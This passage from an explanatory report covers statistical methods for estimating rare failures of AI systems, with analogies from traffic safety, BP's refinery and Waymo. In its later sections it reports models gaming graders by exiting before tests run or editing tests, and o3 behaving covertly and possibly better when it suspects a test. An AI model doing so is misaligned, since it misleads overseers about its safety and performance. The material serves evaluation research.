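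Eshra and colleagues checked the method by running it five times in each of four settings where direct sampling was also feasible. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked.

The intermediate sets can also help developers find the cause of a failure. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest answers, the model used its whole budget on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

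### SCARCE and its monotonicity requirement

Length is an obvious score when the failure is an answer that is too long, but no score is as obvious for how close an image classifier came to a mistake. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with a learned one. An encoder, a program trained on examples of normal and failed cases, turns each case into a vector. A formula called a "ruler" then scores how close the vector lies to the known failures. The rest of the method is subset simulation with this score.

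The team tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They made a million slightly altered copies of each image and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. The average over 100 images held back for the test was 0.004026. These are the results for the most accurate ruler and for traditional subset simulation with settings from an earlier project:

| | SCARCE, best ruler | Traditional subset simulation |
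|---|---|---|
| Average estimated failure rate | 0.004025 | 0.0096 |
| Average error per image | 0.000011 | 0.0057 |
| Queries to the classifier | 667,040 | 447,160 |

The traditional version's estimate was more than double the true rate, which Wang and colleagues attribute to badly placed thresholds, so the comparison is partly a test of those settings. Failures at a rate of 0.4% also aren't very rare, since direct sampling can estimate that rate to within about 10% from 25,000 runs. The experiment shows that a learned score can give accurate estimates, but not that it does so for failures that happen once in a million uses.

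SCARCE requires the share of failures among cases above a score level to increase as that level rises. To see why, suppose a medication assistant writes 100 tenfold overdoses in a million orders, and a tester scores each order by how uncertain the assistant was. If the assistant is usually confident when it makes this mistake, the 100,000 most uncertain orders might contain only two of the overdoses. If those orders form the first level, the failure rate would fall from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000, and a search that continued from there would miss the other 98 overdoses.

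For the estimate to be right, the score has to keep nearly all the failures above each level as well as raise their share. If the most uncertain 100,000 orders contained 50 of the 100 overdoses, the failure rate there would be five times the overall rate, so the share would rise as required. But the search would have lost the other 50, and the final estimate would be about half the true rate.

The tester needs labelled examples of failures to build the ruler, so SCARCE is of little use for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on overestimates, but have no matching limit on underestimates. Under their assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate never exceeds 20 times the probability it is meant to measure, however early the tester stops.

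### Importance sampling

A tester with full access to a model can make failures common in another way, by creating an altered version that fails often. The altered version's failure rate says little about the original, but the tester can correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, let q(x) be the probability that the altered version does, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. With k answers from the altered version, the estimate is

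(1/k) × [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)].

This method is called importance sampling. Suppose there is only one possible bad answer, which the original gives once in 10,000 answers and the altered version gives half the time. Each bad answer from the altered version counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. If the altered version gives 500 answers, about 250 will be bad, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the original's true rate. Sampling the original directly would take 10,000 answers on average to find one failure.

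In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. It matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also used it to measure how often models flatter users or invent facts. The reduction in answers needed was greater for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

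Importance sampling combines well with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who had mostly relied on the probability of a single sentence. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer to each of 7,725 queries, then used 30% of the queries to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were reliable, although both sets of queries came from the same collection.

Later methods can estimate the probabilities of rarer failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, down to one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training the altered model. However, the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the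 events were simple ones chosen because the team could verify their probabilities.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original writes a dangerous answer of type A once in 100,000 times and one of type B nine times in 100,000. The altered version writes type A half the time but type B only once in a million. In a sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version, the tester will almost certainly see only type A failures and will estimate a rate of one in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The results will look stable because every observed failure has the same small weight. If a single type B answer does turn up, its weight is 0.00009/0.000001 = 90, and the estimate jumps to about 9%, which is 900 times too high. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester can't tell from the observed weights whether the altered version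 covers failures that haven't been observed.

Some researchers combine reweighting with extrapolation. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measure the failure rates of several blends of a model with a less safe version of itself. They then extend the trend from the blends that fail often to estimate how rarely the original model fails.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one blend, because the probabilities of the sampled failures also show how steep the trend is. In one case, a developer had trained a model to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs typically contained no failure either before or after this training, so the developer couldn't tell whether it had helped. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor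 of three of the rate from direct sampling. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates near one in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer pieces that could fail in several ways, reweighting sometimes made large errors, which extrapolation avoided.

### Failures with no intermediate stage

Suppose a medication assistant's doses are either exactly right or 1% too high, except for a rare decimal slip in which it writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The slip has a different cause from the small errors, so their size doesn't indicate how often it happens. In a test of 1,000 orders without a slip, every relative error would be 0 or 0.01, and any trend fitted to these values would make the slip's relative error of 9 look practically impossible.

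Subset simulation fails here too. The orders that are one percent too high all have the same score, so once the tester has kept them, the tester can't pick out the 10% closest to a tenfold overdose. Ties can also cause errors in milder cases. Eshra and colleagues note that two prompts with answers of equal length can bias their estimates, and that RARETRAP doesn't correct for this.

Yang and colleagues discuss an agent that deletes important data, a failure that either happens or doesn't. The ideal score for an unfinished task would be the probability that the agent will go on to delete the data. To calculate it, a tester would have to check every possible continuation and add up the probabilities of those in which the data is deleted. Even GPT-2, a small model, can write about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens. At the start of the task, this score is the failure rate the tester wants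 to know. Training another model to predict the score would require many examples of the failure.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities may still find a usable score. The written orders have no intermediate stage between a correct dose and a tenfold overdose, but the probability the model gives to the overdose can vary between orders. When the assistant writes "5 mg", it may have given "50 mg" a probability of one in 1,000 on one order and one in a billion on another. Jones and colleagues' method could be applied to these probabilities, but the tester has to know which mistake to look for. The method also gives no warning if the mistake depends on something missing from the test, such as a form from one clinic that the assistant always misreads.

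### Several separate ways to fail

Kanjilal and Bect show how subset simulation can miss the most common kind of failure. Their example has two inputs, each drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. Over 99% of failures come from the first input, but at ordinary values, raising the second input moves the score towards failure much faster than raising the first. In a typical run, the search therefore keeps the cases where the second input is high and drops those that would have led to the common failure.

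The true failure rate is about one in 31,000. A simulation run that finds only the rarer kind of failure gives an estimate of about one in 3.5 million, which is over 100 times too low. Kanjilal and Bect repeated the simulation 10,000 times with 500 cases per level. The estimates averaged out almost exactly right because a few runs found the common failure and overestimated its rate, but the typical error of a single run was a factor of nearly 80. A tester who repeated the simulation three times could easily get three similar answers that were all far too low.

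Increasing the number of cases per level to 4,000 reduced the typical error to a factor of about five. Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the possible inputs into regions and search each one separately. With a good division and 500 cases per level, the typical error was a factor of about three, but a division that left both kinds of failure in the same region gave almost no improvement. An engineer who knows the system may be able to choose the regions well, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the ways a language model can fail.

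In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that importance sampling over a model's inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, because it never finds an input that triggers them. They propose a way to grade estimation methods that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero. In their tests on very small models, the choice of penalty affected which method did best. Their own version of multilevel splitting often did best when the two kinds of error counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted much more.

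That older method comes from Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). It splits the model's internal state on each input into two components, then recombines components from different inputs. A sample of 1,000 inputs gives a million combinations, some of which may produce the failure even if none of the original inputs did. The method treats the two components as independent, but they often aren't, which is a likely source of the overestimates. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for more work on methods that don't require finding an input that makes the system fail, because these methods could detect a broader range of catastrophic behaviour.

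### Test inputs unlike those in use

All these methods estimate a failure rate for the inputs the tester chose. RARETRAP's random strings of tokens are very different from what people type, and changing the model that produces them can change the result up to 100-fold. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated rate of excessive output was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

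Small differences in wording can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how often a model gives harmful answers when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

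Developers can reduce this problem by taking the inputs from real conversations, as OpenAI does in its simulations of deployment. They also need a very accurate judge. If a model fails once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a direct count will contain about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, and didn't study what happens when they don't. They suggest updating the forecast with real queries after release. This would help if people's use of the model changed gradually, but an attacker could find a new and more effective kind of query between forecasts.

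## Testing whether a closeness measure can be trusted

The estimates in the previous section are only as good as the scores they start from. A developer who wants to use a closeness measure as evidence of safety should therefore test the measure as well as the system. This is what the measure needs, with a reason and a test for each requirement:

| Requirement | Reason | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the order of harm | Buyers and developers pick the system with the better score | Experts rank pairs of outputs by harm, and the tester counts how often the score agrees |
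| One severe error lowers the score clearly | One mistake can kill, however good the rest of the output is | Plant a critical error in correct outputs |
| The reference is sound | A wrong answer key rewards wrong behaviour | Check a random sample of the key |
| Judges agree about severity | Otherwise the score depends on who did the grading | Several judges grade the same errors separately |
| The score comes with its uncertainty | Luck can separate two equally safe systems | Repeat the test and see whether the results stay within the stated range |
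| The test covers the conditions of use | Failures may cluster in situations the test left out | Compare the test cases with records of real use |
| The score survives optimisation | Developers train on scores and select by them | Compare the score with a second measure that nobody optimised |

Some methods demand more than this. SCARCE, for example, gives wrong estimates unless failures become more common at every higher level of its score.

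The uncertainty can be larger than people expect. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the standard American measure of workplace safety, the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. It compares two imaginary companies, a smaller one with 7 such injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and a larger one with 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The smaller company's rate is almost twice as high, but the difference could easily be luck, because the 95% range is 0.69 to 2.95 for the smaller company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the larger.

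### The seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, a tester takes outputs known to be correct and makes two altered copies of each. One copy gets a single critical error, and the other gets several trivial ones. The measure passes if the copy with the critical error scores worse in nearly every pair.

Suppose the correct order is "Give 5 mg twice a day by mouth". The critical copy has 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The trivial copy has three missing letters: "Giv 5 mg twic a day by mouh".

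| Measure | Tenfold overdose | Three typing errors | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | neither |
| Share of words right | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | typing errors |
| Edit distance | 1 | 3 | typing errors |
| Harm weights of 1 and 100 | 100 | 3 | overdose |

Only the harm weights pass, and only if the judge notices the overdose and grades it as severe. The result also depends on the number of trivial errors. With the weights from the translation study, where a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, the overdose would score worse than three typing errors but better than six. A tester should therefore report how many trivial errors count as much as one critical error.

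The critical errors should be ones that change the outcome. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts tests of customer-service agents to Southeast Asian languages, offers a model for choosing them. Native speakers graded its translation errors by their effect on the task. A Vietnamese translation that turned "agent" into "travel agent" was a minor issue, while turning "gift card" into "credit card" was serious because it could send a refund to the wrong place.

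Real errors can change as little of the text as planted ones. In *From Detection to Understanding* (2026), four experts checked 960 questions and answers about traffic videos. Most of the answers they corrected needed only a local change of fact. The median similarity between a wrong answer and its corrected version was 0.95, where 1 means identical. A measure based on matching text would have given most of the wrong answers nearly perfect scores.

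For agents, the tester also has to decide which actions to corrupt. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separates actions that change something, such as cancelling a booking, from those that only look something up. On τ-bench's airline tasks, each extra deviation in an action that changes something was associated with a drop of up to 92% in the odds of success. A drop of that size would reduce a 90% chance of success to about 42%. These figures measure task completion, not harm, so they don't justify ignoring look-ups. An agent that opens the wrong patient's file changes nothing in the database but still violates the patient's privacy.

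The two copies should also share about the same amount of text with the original, unlike the rewrites in the radiology test described earlier. A measure that passes on all of 300 pairs could still fail on up to 1% of errors of the kinds the tester planted, and its failure rate on kinds that nobody thought of remains unknown.

### Errors in the answer key

A seeded-error test assumes that the tester knows which outputs are correct, but published benchmarks are often wrong about this. *τ-Bench* decides whether an airline agent succeeded by comparing the airline's database at the end of the conversation with a stored, expected version. According to Princeton HAL's AI agent leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions.

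Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of fault. Some stored answers have the wrong passenger details, and some tasks are ambiguous or ask for flights on dates that have already passed. The most worrying stored answers require the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, so an agent can pass those tasks only by breaking the policy. If all 24 faults led to wrong verdicts, an agent that served every customer correctly would score 52%.

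Another weakness of the grading method is that it can pass an agent that does nothing. In some tasks the agent is supposed to refuse, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

*ReIn* (2026) also found unreliable answers and kept only 27 of the 50 airline tasks, although it dropped some of the others for unrelated reasons. The maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

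How people look for such errors affects what they can conclude. The corrections in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised set of questions about long documents, come from questions that one AI system answered confidently but got no credit for. This finds mistakes efficiently, but it can't show how common they are in the whole set, as the paper acknowledges. It probably also favours that system, because its score rises whenever a correction accepts its answer, while nobody looks for wrong answers that got credit. Checking a random sample of questions avoids both problems.

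A tester can then check whether the errors matter. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), experts corrected the answers to 100 questions sampled from a benchmark on database queries. The researchers then scored 16 agents against both the original and corrected answers to see how much their scores and ranks changed.

Even a few errors in a benchmark's answer key are too many for a safety claim. If 1% of the key is wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail about 1% of the time, so the benchmark can't confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000. Testers can get around this by having experts recheck every apparent failure, but they also have to recheck some of the passes, since errors in the key can make real failures look like passes.

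### Whether judges agree about severity

Where no answer key exists, the score depends on judges. The simplest way to check their reliability is to measure how often two judges give the same verdict, but this figure is misleading when severe errors are rare. Suppose two judges grade the same 1,000 outputs and each marks 10 as severe, but only 2 outputs are marked severe by both. They agree on 984 outputs, or 98.4%, even though they disagree on 16 of the 18 that at least one of them marked as severe.

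Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two judges who each picked 10 outputs at random would agree 98.02% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.984 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Human judges can do much better than that. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labelled the actions of computer-operating agents as either in line with the user's task or off-task in one of three ways. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.84. But they were judging the type of action, and agreement about how much an error matters may be lower, as it was among the radiologists in the RadMatch study.

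The medical studies described earlier give mixed evidence on whether language models can judge severity. RadMatch's model agreed with the radiologists on significant errors about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that a model can stand in for an additional radiologist. But GREEN barely distinguished harmful rewrites from harmless ones, and the NOHARM grader often missed advice that an answer only implied.

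A judge's overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on the errors that matter most. Suppose 98 of 100 errors are mild and 2 are severe. A judge that finds 95% of the mild errors and half of the severe ones finds 94% of all errors. The tester should report the rate for severe errors separately. Planting severe errors is a good way to measure that rate, because real ones are scarce.

Even if a judge grades test outputs perfectly, its scores support a safety claim only if they also predict harm in the world. Traffic engineers have been testing for decades whether closeness measures in their field predict harm.

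### Forecasting crashes from near-collisions

Serious crashes at any one junction are rare, so engineers film the traffic and measure how narrowly vehicles miss each other. They fit an extreme value distribution to the closest calls and extrapolate to the point of contact to forecast crashes, much as the forecasts in the previous section extrapolate from the highest scores. They can then compare the forecast with police records.

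Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, did this for right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At 7 of them, the forecast fell within the 95% range estimated from the recorded crashes. The researchers had watched each junction for only eight hours. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would make the forecast as precise as four years of crash records, without waiting for people to get hurt.

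Later results vary. The literature review in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a study by Zheng and colleagues of lane changes on freeways, in which the forecasts differed from the recorded crashes by a relatively large margin.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tried to forecast crashes without filming at all. They simulated five junctions in Leeds with a driving model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. For each pair of vehicles on a collision course, they calculated how many seconds remained before impact. These are the results for four of the junctions:

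| Recorded crashes a year | 95% range | Forecast from near-collisions | Crashes in the simulation, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.08 to 2.41 | 0.24 | 1,752 |
| 2.67 | 1.15 to 5.25 | 4.25 | 47,304 |
| 0.33 | 0.01 to 1.86 | 0.49 | 0 |

The forecasts fell within the range at all five junctions, but the ranges are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would have done so too. A guess of one crash a year for each would have had a lower average error than the forecasts, 0.53 compared with 0.61. That guess requires knowing roughly how many crashes such junctions have, though, while the method needs no crash records.

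The forecasts also depended on how the simulated hours were combined and which simulator was used. When the team pooled the five simulated hours for each junction instead of averaging five separate forecasts, only three of the five results fell within the range. With a traditional simulator that follows fixed driving rules, the same method gave forecasts that were either zero or statistically invalid.

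The last column shows what the team got by counting simulated crashes directly. Five hours is far too short for this, since a single crash in that time scales up to 1,752 a year. But the busiest junction in the table had 27 crashes in five simulated hours, which no real junction has. The driving model's training data contained many near-collisions and hardly any crashes, so the model imitated only the near-collisions well. A developer who tests an AI agent in a simulation could likewise get realistic near failures but unrealistic disasters.

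Near-collisions are good evidence about crashes when the two happen in the same way and differ only in degree. For example, two cars that miss each other by half a second could have collided if one driver had braked slightly later.

### Injury rates at BP

The link is much weaker when minor and major accidents have different causes. On 23 March 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then formed an independent panel, usually called the Baker Panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, who had described the chemical reactor accident mentioned at the start.

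The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, excessive pressure, fires and explosions). Before the accident, BP had mainly used injury rates to measure both. BP took the improvement in these rates as a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of a major accident acceptably. The panel concluded that this reliance on injury rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had "created a false sense of confidence".

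A handrail prevents falls but does nothing about the pressure in a tank, so a refinery can reduce its injury rate without becoming less likely to explode. BP collected some data on process safety, but the panel found it apparently didn't understand or accept what the data indicated. Managers also combined figures as they passed them up the company, until the totals no longer showed the results for individual refineries. The panel also thought workers were probably under-reporting near misses.

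Data from construction support the same conclusion. Hallowell and colleagues analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten companies. They found that 96% to 98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and found no association between injury rates and deaths. This contradicts an old idea in safety management that accidents of different severity occur in fixed ratios and share the same causes. Deaths at ten companies are rare, so the analysis might have missed a weak link, but a manager would need evidence of a strong link to rely on injury rates for preventing deaths.

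An AI developer can make BP's mistake by treating a low rate of rude or clumsy answers as evidence that a model won't help someone build a weapon. Before using mild failures to predict severe ones, the developer should show that both have the same cause.

### Waymo's crashes and construction zones

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare a forecast of how much evidence a safety claim would need with the evidence later collected. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning as the 3/n rule to calculate that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher.

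Stronger claims need far more driving. The fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and about 11 billion to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers. Driving 11 billion miles would take 100 cars around 500 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

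By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries (about 3 instead of 58). An earlier independent analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million miles and also found that the driverless cars crashed less often.

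Waymo needed far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's largest figures because serious injuries are more common than deaths and because its improvement over human drivers is large. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on comparable roads, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower. For deaths alone, 271 million miles is still close to the minimum, and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles.

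The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars had a different problem, driving into construction zones. Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* lists one incident on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April, and one on 18 May in which seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo paused freeway rides in May. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

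If every car involved counts as one failure, there were 13 failures in 38 days, or about one in 29,000 passages, which gives a pass rate above 99.99%. The true pass rate on freeways was probably lower, because Waymo's figure of 10,000 doesn't separate freeways from city streets.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in July after changing its software, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The regulator found an "imminent hazard to public safety", given that workers and equipment were in the construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

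Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these closed lanes, so the incidents don't affect its injury rate. They were near failures, and California based its ban on how bad the next one could be. Because of the ban, nobody will find out whether a collision would have followed. The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, which is good evidence about city streets, because the two apply to different conditions of use.

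The November incidents also show that a repair needs its own test. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* points out that they happened after Waymo had taken corrective action. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 20 November Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes. Federal investigators were also looking into incidents in which Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses. Most of these incidents happened after a software update that Waymo had intended to prevent them.

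### When developers optimise the score

A measure that predicts harm well can stop doing so once people try to improve their scores on it, even if all they do is pick the version that scores best. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model that are all right 90% of the time and tests each on 100 cases. The best score will be about 95% on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, about five of those points are luck, and a second test on new cases would give about 90% on average.

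Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They entered two identical copies of one model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. A company that could test both privately and publish only the better result would have climbed several places without changing the model. The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

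Training is a stronger form of selection, because it can push a model towards outputs that exploit the gap between the score and what the developer wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large model's scores as the truth and trained smaller models to imitate them, then optimised a language model's answers to raise the smaller models' scores. The large model's scores rose at first, then fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

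Partial scores are easy to exploit when a model can reach the goal by a shortcut. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model in training that earned credit when its code passed a set of tests. It learned to make programs quit before all the tests had run. The grading software counted this as success, so the score went up even though the code did not do what the task required.

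*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often finished models cheat on coding tests. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests, and the correct pass rate is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks. A developer who chose the model with the highest pass rate would pick the one that cheated most. Cheating nearly disappeared when the researchers hid the tests from the models, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from training on test results.

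People also change their behaviour to improve a score. A refinery can reduce its count of near misses by preventing them or by not reporting them, and not reporting them is easier. A developer that rewards its staff for few flagged outputs similarly tempts them to loosen the filter.

To detect such effects, a developer can keep a second measure that is not used for training or selection, such as expert grades on a fresh random sample. If the main score rises while the second stays flat, the improvement is probably not real. The second measure also becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to choose between versions, because it is then part of the selection.

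### When a model recognises the test

Hiding the test cases doesn't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The six models in OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, described earlier, did worse in the test. Doing better in a test than in real use is more dangerous, because it makes a system look safer than it is.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for instance by secretly withholding information from its user. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests. But after the training, the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers varied how aware the model was of being tested,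 it acted covertly less often the more aware it was. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the tests, and that part would not carry over to ordinary work.

A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Let a be the share of cases that a model takes for a test, r its failure rate in those cases, and u its failure rate in the others. Then

measured failure rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

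Suppose r is 0.1% and u is 5%. If the model recognises a traditional test 99% of the time, it fails in about 0.15% of test cases. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time in real use, it fails there in about 4.8% of cases, 32 times as often.

A tester can reduce the error by drawing cases from real conversations, which GPT-5.2 rarely recognised as tests. Reporting results separately for cases where the model's reasoning mentions a test also helps, but this can miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing it down.

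A model can also mistake real work for a test. The newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulated hacking incident correctly concluded that they were in a simulation, but a model that reached the same conclusion while connected to a real company's network could do damage.

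## Using a closeness score in a safety argument

A measure that meets all these requirements may still not show whether a system is safe enough to use. The developer also has to define "safe enough" precisely and show how the score relates to that definition.

### From a score to a claim

Because the evidence comes from a limited number of tests, a complete safety claim states a level of confidence in addition to the harm, the probability limit and the conditions of use:

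P(harm of severity s or worse | conditions of use C) < p, with confidence 1 − α.

In the earlier example, a developer might aim for 95% confidence (α = 5%) that fewer than one medication order in a million leads to a death in outpatient care for adults.

Test scores don't count deaths, so the developer has to connect the two. Suppose that tenfold overdoses are the only errors that can kill. Then

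P(death) = P(overdose) × P(pharmacist misses it | overdose) × P(patient dies | pharmacist misses it).

If pharmacists miss at most one overdose in 100, and at most one in ten patients who receive an overdose die, the claim of fewer than one death per million orders holds as long as the assistant writes fewer than one overdose per 1,000 orders. A test of 3,000 orders with no overdoses is enough to show this, whereas counting deaths directly would take three million orders.

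The shortcut replaces one uncertain figure with three. If the developer has 95% confidence in each, the confidence that all three are right may be as low as 85%. To be 95% confident in all three together, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the number of orders required from 3,000 to about 4,100. The pharmacists' figure also has to come from overdoses like the ones this assistant writes, since reviewers may miss plausible errors more often than absurd ones. If a wrong drug can also kill, the developer has to repeat these steps for wrong drugs.

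### An aircraft that looks for "No Entry" signs

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from an acceptable risk and works back to the score a neural network needs. Its example is a camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area.

The derivation starts with the severity of a faulty warning, which engineers had rated as a minor failure. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. The rating is mild because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, and the system is only extra protection. The engineers divided the allowance among the parts of the system and gave the sign detector 4 failures in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, so they halved this figure, allowing the detector to miss a sign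 in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

An aircraft taxiing at the maximum speed of 15.4 metres per second travels 46 m during the three seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 m while braking. The detector has to work from at most 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. In that time it processes 12 images. The neural network classifies each image separately, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six, in any order.

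The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more images. Let q be the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, and

P(missed sign) = the sum of C(12, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(12 − i) for i from 7 to 12.

With q = 0.1, the terms are:

| Images in which the network misses the sign | Calculation | Probability |
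|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | sum of the last four terms | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

This is about one missed sign in 20,000, a quarter of the objective's rate of one in 5,000. The system would barely meet the objective at q = 0.124, and Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin. A system can thus be right more than 99.98% of the time even if it uses a network with 90% accuracy.

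The result depends on several choices. Pai considers requiring five, six or seven detections, with allowed miss rates between about 0.087 and 0.177. Requiring fewer detections makes real signs easier to confirm but probably makes false alarms more common. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and says ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different distribution and settled on five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19. By the binomial formula, a system meeting those requirements could miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the objective.

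Pai also calculates how many images a tester needs to estimate q well enough. The formula is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

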